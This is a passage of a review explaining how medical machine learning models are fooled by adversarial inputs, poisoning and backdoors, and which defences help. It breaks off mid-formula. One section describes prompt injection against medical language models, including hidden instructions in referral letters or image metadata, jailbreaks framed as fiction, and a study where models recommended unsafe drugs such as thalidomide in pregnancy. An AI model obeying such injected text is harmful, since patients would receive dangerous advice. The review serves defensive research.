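# When machine learning models that can be fooled are acceptable in safety-critical medical devices

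## What is a learned component, and what makes it vulnerable to attack?

Many medical devices now contain learned components, which are parts that get their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers give a program thousands of labelled examples, such as heart tracings that doctors have already diagnosed, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers (its weights) until its answers match the labels. Learned components can detect irregular heartbeats, pick out signs of disease on scans and estimate insulin doses. They also share a weakness that researchers call adversarial vulnerability. Someone who deliberately alters a component's inputs or training data can make it produce a harmful output, sometimes one the attacker chose.

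A smart watch or stick-on chest patch can record a heart tracing called a single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG). *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a neural network that had won a 2017 public competition for classifying such tracings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms or noise. The network classified one healthy tracing as normal with 99% confidence. After the researchers added a faint, smooth ripple, it classified the same tracing as atrial fibrillation with 100% confidence. Altering a second tracing, from a patient with atrial fibrillation, made the network classify it as normal. Two specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered tracings and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs showed the same rhythm.

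This was a research model running on stored recordings. Medical Xpress's *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reported the researchers' caveat that a hacker would struggle to repeat the result with data from a real device.

A false alarm from a watch will most likely send its owner to a doctor, who takes another ECG. Other learned components leave less time to catch an error. *SAMD* (2026) describes a blood glucose management system in which a sensor measures the patient's glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to a phone app. The system estimates how much insulin the patient needs. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) considers an attacker who wants the model in such a system to predict high glucose when the true level is normal or low. Insulin lowers glucose,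 so a dose based on that prediction could make a patient whose glucose is already low lose consciousness or die.

Dosing insulin is in that case a high-consequence function, meaning that a wrong output can lead to death or irreversible injury before anyone corrects it. If the patient checks a finger-prick reading before every injection, the same model with the same weakness is much less dangerous, because the patient has a chance to catch the error.

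### What an attacker can alter

Any claim about whether a model is safe from attack depends on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can access and wants. In the ECG experiment, the attacker knows the network's weights, can change the signal before the network processes it, and wants a wrong diagnosis. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the network's design but not its weights.

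White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test the worst case. But keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, work out the alteration on it, and try that alteration on the target. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, note that models trained for the same task often fail on the same altered inputs even when their weights differ.

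Four kinds of attack come up repeatedly with medical devices:

- An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The ECG ripple is an example.
- Data poisoning alters the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The attacker may need to control only part of the data. In the backdoor version, the attacker trains in a response to a particular mark, and the model misbehaves when an input carries that mark. Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen (2022), in *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, point out that damage to a model does harm at scale, where an attack on a single device does harm locally.
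- Prompt injection hides instructions in the text or images that a language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) reads, so that it follows them. The model receives the developer's instructions and the outside material joined together, so a sentence buried in a referral letter could work as a command. Vassilev and colleagues list false summaries and suppressed information among the possible results.
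- False data injection replaces or changes the readings that a device receives from a sensor, a network or another device. As *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) explains, an attacker can do this through neighbouring equipment without ever breaking into the device that holds the model.

False data injection overlaps with evasion, because tampering with a reading is one way to deliver an altered input. But it doesn't always depend on a weakness in the model. If someone replaces a low glucose reading with a high one, even an insulin pump that follows hand-written rules will overdose the patient. The remedy in that case is to protect the reading. A subtle change to the input that only a learned component responds to is a different problem.

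### Why small changes can flip an output

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a very simple model. Suppose it takes a greyscale image, multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, and adds everything up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x values are the pixel brightnesses, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Training has fixed the weights w and the constant b. A standard formula, probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), turns the score into a predicted probability of disease. A score of 0 gives 50%, and −2 gives about 12%.

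Now let an attacker change each pixel by at most a small amount e. To push the score up as far as possible, they brighten every pixel that has a positive weight and darken every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then adds e times the absolute value of its weight, and nothing cancels out. The score rises by

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which equals e times the number of pixels times the mean absolute weight. (Pixels that are already fully black or white may have no room to move, so this is an upper limit.) Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set out this argument and drew the consequence: the change to any one pixel stays tiny, while the total effect grows with the number of pixels.

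Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, and the mean absolute weight is 0.01. Let e be 2/255, which is two steps on a digital image's usual 256-step brightness scale and very hard to see. The absolute weights add up to about 502, so the score rises by about 502 × 2/255, or 3.9, with the average pixel contributing less than 0.0001. An image that started with a score of −1.99, or a 12% probability of disease, ends at about +1.94, or 87%.

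Real linear models behave this way too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the worst-case change raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. However, they allowed a much larger e, a quarter of the brightness range.

A deep neural network stacks many layers of such sums with non-linear steps in between, so no single list of weights shows which way to push each pixel. An attacker can instead use the gradient, which gives, for each input value, how fast the network's error would grow if that value increased slightly. Developers use closely related gradients during training to adjust the weights and reduce the error, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase it.

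Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It keeps only the sign of each gradient value and moves every input value by e in the harmful direction. This produces the exact worst case for the simple model above, but only an approximation for a deep network, because the gradient changes as the input moves. To account for this, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. After every step, it pulls back any value that has moved more than e from the original. On ECGs, ordinary PGD leaves square-edged artefacts that no heart would produce, so Han and colleagues restricted their search to smooth ripples.

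Gradient attacks are known to work on deep networks, but the reason they work is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the underlying assumption that a network is effectively linear near a given input. It found the assumption false, because the networks were more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The worked example is therefore exact for a linear model but only a rough guide to a deep one.

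Wiedeman and Wang prefer a different explanation, in which training data contain statistical patterns that mean nothing to a person but correlate with the diagnosis. Training rewards only accuracy, so the network learns to rely on those patterns, and a small change can disturb them. This fits what Han and colleagues say about human readers, who rely on coarse features such as the interval between heartbeats, which a faint ripple hardly changes.

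### How this differs from noise, drift and bugs

A model that tolerates the ordinary interference in medical signals may still be fooled by a faint, deliberate ripple. Suppose that in the worked example, where every weight has a size of 0.01, each pixel instead goes up or down by 2/255 at random. Most of the contributions cancel, so the score typically shifts by about 0.018, compared with 3.9 for the deliberate ripple, and the predicted probability stays close to 12%. The ratio between the two shifts is 224, the square root of the number of pixels, so the gap is wider for larger images.

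Real interference is messier than independent random pixels, and it does cause errors. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* measured its effect on networks trained on clean ECGs, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed and false detections. Baseline wander, a slow drift of the whole tracing, lowered the score by less than 0.04. Patient movement and shifting electrodes lowered it by about 0.1 or 0.2, depending on how the researchers had turned the signal into an image. Han and colleagues' ripples had a much larger effect, changing the diagnosis on 74% of the tracings that their network had classified correctly, though the comparison is loose because the networks differed. Noise doesn't reliably undo an attack either. When Han and colleagues added random noise to one altered tracing 1,000 times and smoothed the results,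 the network got all 1,000 wrong.

Data drift is an unintended change in a model's inputs. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a device approved on one group of patients may be used on another, so the inputs differ from the training data. Drift tends to affect many patients in the same way, so a hospital that compares outputs with later diagnoses has a fair chance of noticing it. An attacker, however, can target a single patient and leave average accuracy unchanged. Wiedeman and Wang warn that the harmful changes an attacker could make can't be ruled out as natural occurrences, which would give a manufacturer reason to care about them even if it expected no attackers.

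With an ordinary software bug, code does something its programmer didn't intend, and an engineer can find the faulty lines and rewrite them. When a model is fooled, the code may be running exactly as intended, with the error coming from thousands or millions of weights that together produce good answers on normal inputs. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, stress that neither overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) nor incomplete training accounts for the problem. A real attack may well involve both a software bug and a vulnerable model. If someone uses a flaw in a glucose meter's Bluetooth link to alter its readings, the manufacturer can patch the link, but the model will respond to altered readings as it did before.

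### What "unresolved" means

No known defence removes adversarial vulnerability, though some make attacks harder while reducing accuracy or increasing computing time. Vassilev and colleagues describe many of the advances as empirical, adopted because they appear to work and without a general proof of security. Stronger attacks have broken a large number of them. Some theoretical results suggest that a fully robust system may be mathematically impossible without further assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest that designers may assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model takes in untrusted material.

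A manufacturer therefore knows about the weakness when the device goes on sale, and no update now available will remove it. Models may still differ in how easily they are fooled, and the weakness doesn't mean that anyone is attacking them. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 ophthalmology review, found no description of a real-life adversarial attack in medicine. This is perhaps only slightly reassuring, because a hospital could easily mistake a successful attack for ordinary model error. The reviewers also asked the owners of several commercial models to let them test for the weakness, and none agreed.

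Regulators and hospitals have to decide which devices to accept while the weakness remains. They need to determine when it makes a model unsuitable for a high-consequence function, and which uses, if any, carry only low or moderate risk even when an attacker could fool the model. They also need to determine how device risk classes, the legal categories that determine how strictly regulators review a device, could be used to set the threshold of acceptability.

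## How easily are medical models fooled?

An attacker with full access to a medical model can usually make it fail on a large share of its inputs. Results for attackers without that access range from almost no success to near-total success. Nearly all the evidence comes from research models running on stored data, so it is a better guide to how fragile the models are than to how often patients would be harmed.

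### Early tests on images and ECGs

In a 2018 preprint, followed by a 2019 paper in *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers they had trained on public data. One detected diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) in photographs of the back of the eye, another detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three started from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to recognise everyday objects using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Developers often rely on this step, called pre-training, when they have few medical images.

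The researchers tried two evasion attacks. PGD changed each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five of the usual 256 brightness steps. The other attack pasted a conspicuous patch onto the image. In the black-box versions, the substitute was a separately trained model of the same design. The table shows the percentage of test images each classifier got right.

| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
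| Unaltered image | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Tossing a coin would give the right answer about half the time, so a score of 0% means the attacker controlled the answer on every image. The classifiers' average confidence under white-box PGD was 100%, so a rule that sends doubtful cases to a doctor would not have caught the errors. In the control, shown in the last row, covering part of the picture with a piece of a genuine image lowered accuracy much less, so the patches didn't work just by hiding the disease.

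Other early tests on chest X-rays gave similar results. *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) covered ten attacks on two networks. The gradient-based attacks succeeded every time, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023). Han and colleagues used their ripple attack to show that ECG classifiers are vulnerable too (*Nature Medicine*, 2020).

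One retinal test was more encouraging. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Shah and colleagues (2018) designed image alterations to fool one neural network, then tried them on two other systems. Accuracy fell by 45% for a second neural network but by only 0.6% for a hybrid system based on detecting lesions. However, the researchers hadn't designed the alterations for the hybrid system, and an attacker who targeted it directly might do much better.

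In a 2021 study, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, researchers trained a model on part of a collection of 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They then used image generators to insert signs of cancer into healthy mammograms and remove them from cancerous ones. Five radiologists tried to pick out the altered images over five sessions, which included some training in what to look for.

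Such a forgery may not fool the model in the same sense as a faint perturbation does. If someone removes every sign of a tumour, a model that answers "no cancer" has read the image correctly, and a radiologist might well give the same answer. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, therefore treated forged content as a separate threat. They also thought it less likely, because realistic forgeries were hard to make and control. Image generators have improved a lot since then.

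### Chest X-rays redrawn by an image generator

PGD can leave unnatural patterns on X-rays, as it does on ECGs. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to produce pictures by removing noise. The generator redraws a real chest X-ray guided by a text prompt, and the attacker tunes the prompt's numerical form until a classifier misreads the result. The tuning requires gradients from the classifier, so this is a white-box attack.

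Pal and colleagues measured the damage with AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the classifier tends to score healthy images higher than diseased ones.

They first tested three networks that detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.39 for the first network, from 0.76 to 0.56 for the second and from 0.68 to 0.40 for the third. When the task covered 15 diseases, AUROC fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. The networks made errors in both directions, classifying one X-ray with abnormal shadowing as normal and a normal one as showing an enlarged heart.

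A clinician then compared the diagnostic content of the original and altered images. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images, which is good evidence that the classifiers had failed on images a person would still read correctly. For the multi-disease images, the figure was only 73.8%. The attack changed the clinician's reading of the rest, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors there may have been reasonable readings of the altered images. Pal and colleagues call this an initial assessment and want several radiologists to repeat it.

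The new attack degraded every network's performance more than PGD and two other established attacks did. The experiment shows that an altered X-ray can look realistic and still fool a classifier, but the ranking of the attacks is less convincing because the older ones look oddly weak. PGD lowered one network's AUROC for atelectasis only from 0.76 to 0.75, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' white-box PGD reduced AUROC to zero on all three of their tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether the altered images would fool a model whose gradients the attacker can't obtain.

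### A CT model that affects patients indirectly

Some models influence care without assessing a patient. Hospitals try to use the lowest radiation dose that still gives a useful CT scan, and a "model observer" can estimate whether a person would notice a small, faint object at a given dose. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked one such model in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*. The data were 30,000 images of a plastic test object containing cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide. For each image, the model estimated on a scale from 0 to 3 how confident a human viewer would be that a cylinder was present, and marked the cylinder's position.

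With white-box access, a one-step gradient attack changed the rating on up to about 75% of images while the alteration remained invisible. Moving the marked position was harder, with about 42% success for moderate changes. The researchers also tried the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that will work. It succeeded on about 52% of images for the rating and 55% for the position. (Retraining the model on attacked images cut these rates sharply.)

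These figures count a shift of one point on the four-point scale as a success, so the 75% doesn't mean that the model overlooked three cylinders out of four. Still, a hospital that relied on a fooled model to set its scanning protocol might choose a dose too low to show small lesions, or one higher than necessary, for every patient scanned under that protocol.

Balli and colleagues also found that successful attacks left overall brightness statistics almost the same but considerably changed some measures of fine texture, one of them by about 35%. This fits the view that networks rely partly on patterns that people ignore.

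### Language models that give medical advice

Prompt injection requires only a way to get text into the model's input, not gradients. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial language models. They used a webhook, an automatic link between programs, to simulate an attacker's interference, and counted how often the models then recommended unsafe treatment. The attack succeeded in 94.4% of trials.

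It also succeeded in 91.7% of the scenarios that the researchers classed as extremely harmful. These included recommending drugs such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, during pregnancy. The two rates are close, so the models' safeguards apparently gave little extra protection in these scenarios.

The researchers supplied the injection themselves, so the 94.4% is an estimate of how often a model obeys a malicious instruction once it receives one, not of how often an attacker could deliver one. But "success" here is closer to patient harm than in most image experiments, because the output is a treatment recommendation rather than just a changed label.

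The source of the instruction also matters. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, in which a user's own prompt overrides the developer's instructions, from indirect injection. A direct attacker might ask a poorly secured hospital system for the names of all patients with HIV. An indirect injection might be a sentence buried in a referral letter, and neither the doctor nor the patient may know it is there. Jailbreaking is a related attack in which a user gets around the model's safeguards, for example by presenting a dangerous request as fiction.

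Models that read images as well as text give an attacker more places to hide an instruction. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2025, lists invisible characters, file metadata and the image itself among them. A person checking the scan would have no reason to look in some of these places. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in surgery, where there may be less time to question bad advice, in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. Attackers can also target fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular job. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) covers these attacks alongside malicious prompts.

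### When does an attack carry over to another model?

If attackers don't have the target model's weights, their success depends largely on how closely they can imitate it with a model of their own. An alteration developed on one model can also fool another, which researchers call transfer. Bortsova and colleagues consider transfer the most realistic threat to medical image models, and they tested which design choices make it more likely.

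In one experiment, the target models were trained on small datasets, and the attacker's substitute models were trained on larger datasets that shared no images with the small ones. Some pairs of models were pre-trained on ImageNet, and others started from random weights. The table gives the target models' AUROC, averaged over two network designs and two gradient attacks that could change each pixel by at most 0.02.

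| Target and substitute models | Retina | Radiology | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Pre-trained, same design | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Pre-trained, different designs | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random start, no attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random start, same design | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Random start, different designs | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The pre-trained retinal model's performance dropped sharply even though the attacker had none of its training images. The performance of models that started from random weights barely changed. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that shared pre-training may give two models similar boundaries between diagnoses, so an alteration that moves an image across one model's boundary also moves it across the other's. This may also help explain why Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attacks worked so well, since their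 substitute model had the same design and pre-training as the target.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems avoid relying only on standard pre-trained networks and public data, and that they keep design details private. The table shows that without pre-training, the retinal model's AUROC was 0.61 before any attack, which is close to guessing, so its resistance to attack is of very little use. The pathology model performed slightly better without pre-training, so following the advice there would have almost no drawback. However, attacks on randomly initialized models trained on more data could still lower performance by up to 35%.

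A larger study of transfer is much harder to interpret. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran 3,500 combinations of model, dataset, attack and size of alteration. They compared convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches, with vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other. Alterations made to fool one transformer also fooled another 91% to 93% of the time. Between convolutional networks, the rate was 72% to 82%. They didn't test whether alterations transferred between the two types of model.

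Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet and never trained them on the medical images. They counted every wrong answer after an alteration as a successful attack, and they give no accuracy for unaltered images. A network that has never learned to recognise skin lesions will get most of them wrong whether or not the images are altered.

Another of their results supports this reading. Allowing alterations 16 times larger hardly changed the success rate, which rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% for transfer between convolutional networks. Curl and colleagues conclude that success and visible distortion measure different things. A simpler explanation is that many of the answers were already wrong before the attack, in which case the high rates are weak evidence of how well attacks transfer between working medical models.

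### Why chest X-ray results disagree

The same chest X-ray model can look fragile or fairly robust depending on how researchers test it. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier papers and found that every one used a single chest X-ray dataset. Nine tested only one network design, nine reduced the diagnosis to two possible answers, and only five considered an attacker with less than full access to the model.

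They then ran their own tests on models covering 18 diseases, using three public collections of X-rays. They measured robust accuracy, the share of cases a model still gets right when an attacker alters each input within a stated limit. In their main comparison, the limit was a change of one brightness step per pixel.

The ranking of the models depended on how a correct answer was defined. When only the top answer counted, the best model was one trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its robust accuracy averaged 15.4%, about ten times that of a model trained on another collection, CheXpert. When Ghamizi and colleagues instead compared each model's top three answers with the true diagnoses, a model trained on all three collections came first, with 35.6%.

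The choice of test images also mattered. On the third collection, PadChest, a model trained on PadChest images reached 53.59% on the top-three measure, more than three times the NIH model's score. A ResNet was more robust on PadChest, while a DenseNet was more robust on the NIH images.

Counting more than one of a model's answers is reasonable because a patient can have several diseases at once and radiologists often disagree about which is most likely. But a correct diagnosis ranked third is of little use if the device reports only the first.

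Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of 100% attack success on chest X-rays are far from true, but their data give some reason to doubt that conclusion. Allowing larger changes to the image gives an attacker more options, so robust accuracy should fall or stay level. On the top-answer measure, it rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. They suspect that the attack's 25 steps were too few to search the larger space, and an attack that stops too early makes a model look more robust than it is. The finding that results depend on the dataset and metric is therefore more reliable than the robustness figures.

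A success rate also counts all mistakes equally. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore tried an attack that pushes a model towards diseases that rarely occur with the true one, because they considered such mistakes more harmful. The combined model's top-three score was 32.12% under the ordinary attack and 11.12% under this one.

Researchers disagree about whether models that detect more diseases are easier to fool. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that they are, which would mean that tests with only two possible answers overestimate robustness. They also cite Ma and colleagues, who found that PGD succeeded more than 99% of the time with two, three or four labels, but that models seemed to become slightly less vulnerable as labels were added. Different definitions of success may explain part of the disagreement. Pal and colleagues, for instance, count an attack on a multi-disease model as successful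 only if it hides every disease present.

### Would the change survive a real camera or scanner?

Most of these attacks alter a finished digital file. PGD also needs a new alteration for each image, so the attacker must have the image before the model does. But the same patch works on any image and in any position. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a patch could therefore work as a physical object during image capture, but they tested patches only by pasting them into stored images.

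Other researchers had argued that, for self-driving cars, changing distances and angles would stop most adversarial images from working. Finlayson and colleagues reply that medicine has less of this protection because clinics standardise the patient's position and the exposure. This is plausible but needs testing. For example, an alteration made before a CT scan would have to survive the calculation that turns raw scanner measurements into a picture, and Balli and colleagues altered only finished pictures. Han and colleagues had a similar doubt about using their ECG attack on real devices.

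Real-time attacks would also be easier if one fixed alteration fooled a model on many different inputs, because an attacker could prepare it in advance without seeing the patient's image. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2020 study by Hirano and colleagues, who found that such universal alterations can make diagnostic networks fail.

Bortsova and colleagues found that alterations of up to 0.02 per pixel were almost invisible in retinal and pathology images but faintly visible in radiology images. They judged this by eye and with a similarity formula, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts. But experts may not settle the matter for borderline cases. Finlayson and colleagues point out that specialists often disagree about those images anyway, so a reviewer could mistake a successful attack for an ordinary difference of opinion.

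### Few tests on commercial devices

Finlayson, Bortsova, Pal, Balli and their colleagues attacked research models, not commercial devices that a regulator had authorised. Lee and colleagues attacked commercial language models, but a company can sell a language model without authorisation as a medical device.

Commercial medical models are hard to test, largely because researchers struggle to get access to them. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* reports that its two authors' requests to test commercial eye models all failed, even though they had told the companies that a successful attack would show how to improve the product and would not discredit it. Researchers could instead send altered images through a company's ordinary interface, but the authors expect this to be expensive, and the company might notice a series of nearly identical pictures. They also say they could not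 publish the results.

Commercial models could be more robust than research models, or just as easily fooled. Finlayson and colleagues observed in 2018 that nearly all the most successful published methods for medical images started from one of a few pre-trained networks. If a manufacturer also started from one of these networks, an attacker might be able to build a useful substitute for the device's model without having access to it.

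## Can the weakness be removed?

Manufacturers can make a model harder to fool, but no known method makes it impossible to fool. They can train the model on inputs altered to fool it, combine several networks that fail in different ways, run the model on several noisy copies of an input and take the most common answer, or screen for altered inputs. Some of these methods make the model less accurate for ordinary patients. Most of the large-scale evidence comes from everyday photographs, and only a few experiments measure how much accuracy is lost in medicine.

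### Training on attacked inputs

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answer for each attacked input. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over d of L(w, x + d, y) ], where every |dᵢ| ≤ e

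Here w stands for the model's weights, x for a training input, y for its correct label and L for the size of the error. The maximum inside the brackets is the largest error an attacker can cause with a change d within the limit e. To solve the minimum, the developer chooses weights that keep this error low on average. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so developers usually approximate it with PGD and repeat the attack for every batch of training data. With ten PGD steps, training needs about eleven times as many passes through the network as usual.

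The linear model from the first section shows why adversarial training can reduce accuracy. In that model, larger weights let an attacker shift the score further. Adversarial training counts that shift as part of the error, so it favours smaller weights. The model then loses some of what the larger weights contributed on ordinary images.

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended image classifiers. Its organisers test entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so the results are comparable. The table shows the most robust model for each of three collections of everyday photographs, according to Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, an undated copy of the project's list.

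| Photographs | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The weakness has been reduced. Ordinary networks score 0% under attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* includes a copy of the ranking from about the end of 2020, in which Madry and colleagues' 2018 model scored 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and the best model scored 65.87%.

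Progress since 2024 is harder to judge. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in first place. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found no model on the ranking newer than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models. Bunzel also reports 75.28% for a CIFAR-10 model that the project's list puts at 73.10%, so the best score is uncertain by a point or two.

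*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which presented the 73.71% model, gives two reasons to doubt that any model can reach 100% on this test. More data and computing power help, but the gains level off, and people also failed to recognise many of the altered pictures that the model got wrong. A wrong answer isn't really a flaw in the model if the alteration has destroyed what the picture shows. This is less reassuring for medical models, because specialists still read most of Han and colleagues' altered ECGs as they had read the originals, and a clinician did the same with most of Pal and colleagues' altered X-rays.

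### What adversarial training costs

Bunzel compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. The defended models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the test. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published an accuracy figure for the exact one. On ImageNet, where every comparison used the exact design, the gap was 8.5 points.

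If a medical classifier lost as much, it would misread about 85 more patients in every 1,000, whether or not anyone attacked it. If attackers rarely reach the device, these extra errors could easily do more harm than the attacks. Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Bunzel finds that newer defended models have come closer to ordinary ones, though a substantial gap remains.

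In medicine, how much ordinary accuracy is lost to adversarial training seems to depend heavily on the task. Wiedeman and Wang trained ensembles (small groups of networks) to classify ECGs. On single-lead tracings with four possible answers, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy only from 83.8% to 83.4% and raised accuracy under a fairly strong PGD attack from 2.8% to 53.3%. On 12-lead tracings with nine possible answers, ordinary accuracy fell from 80.3% to 58.4%, and the ensemble was still right only about 1% of the time under the strongest attacks. Wiedeman and Wang think the 12-lead task needed much larger networks and more training.

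Pal and colleagues tested defences on a chest X-ray classifier whose AUROC had fallen from 0.80 to 0.44 under their diffusion attack. Blurring the image or compressing it as a JPEG raised AUROC to only about 0.46. Adversarial training raised it to 0.54 at best, barely better than guessing. However, they retrained the classifier on altered images made in advance, and recomputing the attack at every training step might work better.

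Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report a much better trade-off between robustness and accuracy on skin images. They report that adversarial training cut successful evasion attacks by 58%, with a 12% drop in ordinary accuracy. Adding image filters reportedly blocked 72% of attacks, with a drop of only 3%. But the only attack in their methods section is data poisoning, so it is unclear how they measured the evasion results, and I put little weight on them.

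Adversarial training also prepares a model for only one kind of change. A model trained against small changes to every pixel has no particular protection against a pasted patch, a redrawn image or poisoned training data. It may also perform worse on some ordinary problems. In an example from the project page reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of pictures correctly under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage. But fog lowers contrast, and contrast also varies between X-ray machines, so a manufacturer should check for this effect before releasing a hardened model.

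### Combining networks that fail differently

An ordinary ensemble has limited value when its networks share the same weaknesses, so Wiedeman and Wang tried to make the networks rely on different features. Their first method, decorrelation, adds a penalty during training when one network's internal features closely predict another's. Their second, Fourier partitioning, splits each tracing by frequency and gives each network a different band. Decorrelation added about 10 minutes to each network's training time of roughly 350 minutes, and partitioning added no noticeable time.

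Even an ordinary ensemble helped against weak attacks. Han and colleagues' ripples had fooled a single network 74% of the time, but the ensemble's error rate was 33% against ripples of the same strength. Stronger attacks aimed at the whole ensemble reduced its accuracy to close to zero, and combining the two new methods didn't prevent this.

The new methods were more useful for recognising doubtful cases. When the networks disagree, a device can mark the case as uncertain and pass it to a doctor. Under the fairly strong PGD attack on single-lead tracings, the ensemble that used both methods marked 68% of its wrong answers as uncertain, compared with 16% for the ordinary ensemble, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Accuracy on unaltered tracings didn't fall.

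That still leaves about a third of the wrong answers looking trustworthy. An attacker who knew about the check could also search for an alteration that makes all the networks give the same wrong answer. Passing a case to a doctor helps only if the doctor has time to look at it and gets it right. When Wiedeman and Wang simulated this arrangement, they assumed the doctors answered correctly.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

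In randomised smoothing, the device makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, known as certified robustness, that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the output. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sets out the standard version.

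The guarantee measures the size of a change as a single distance. To calculate it, square the change to each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. Suppose there are two possible answers, the noise has standard deviation s, and at least a share p of noisy copies get the leading answer. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, that share can fall no lower than

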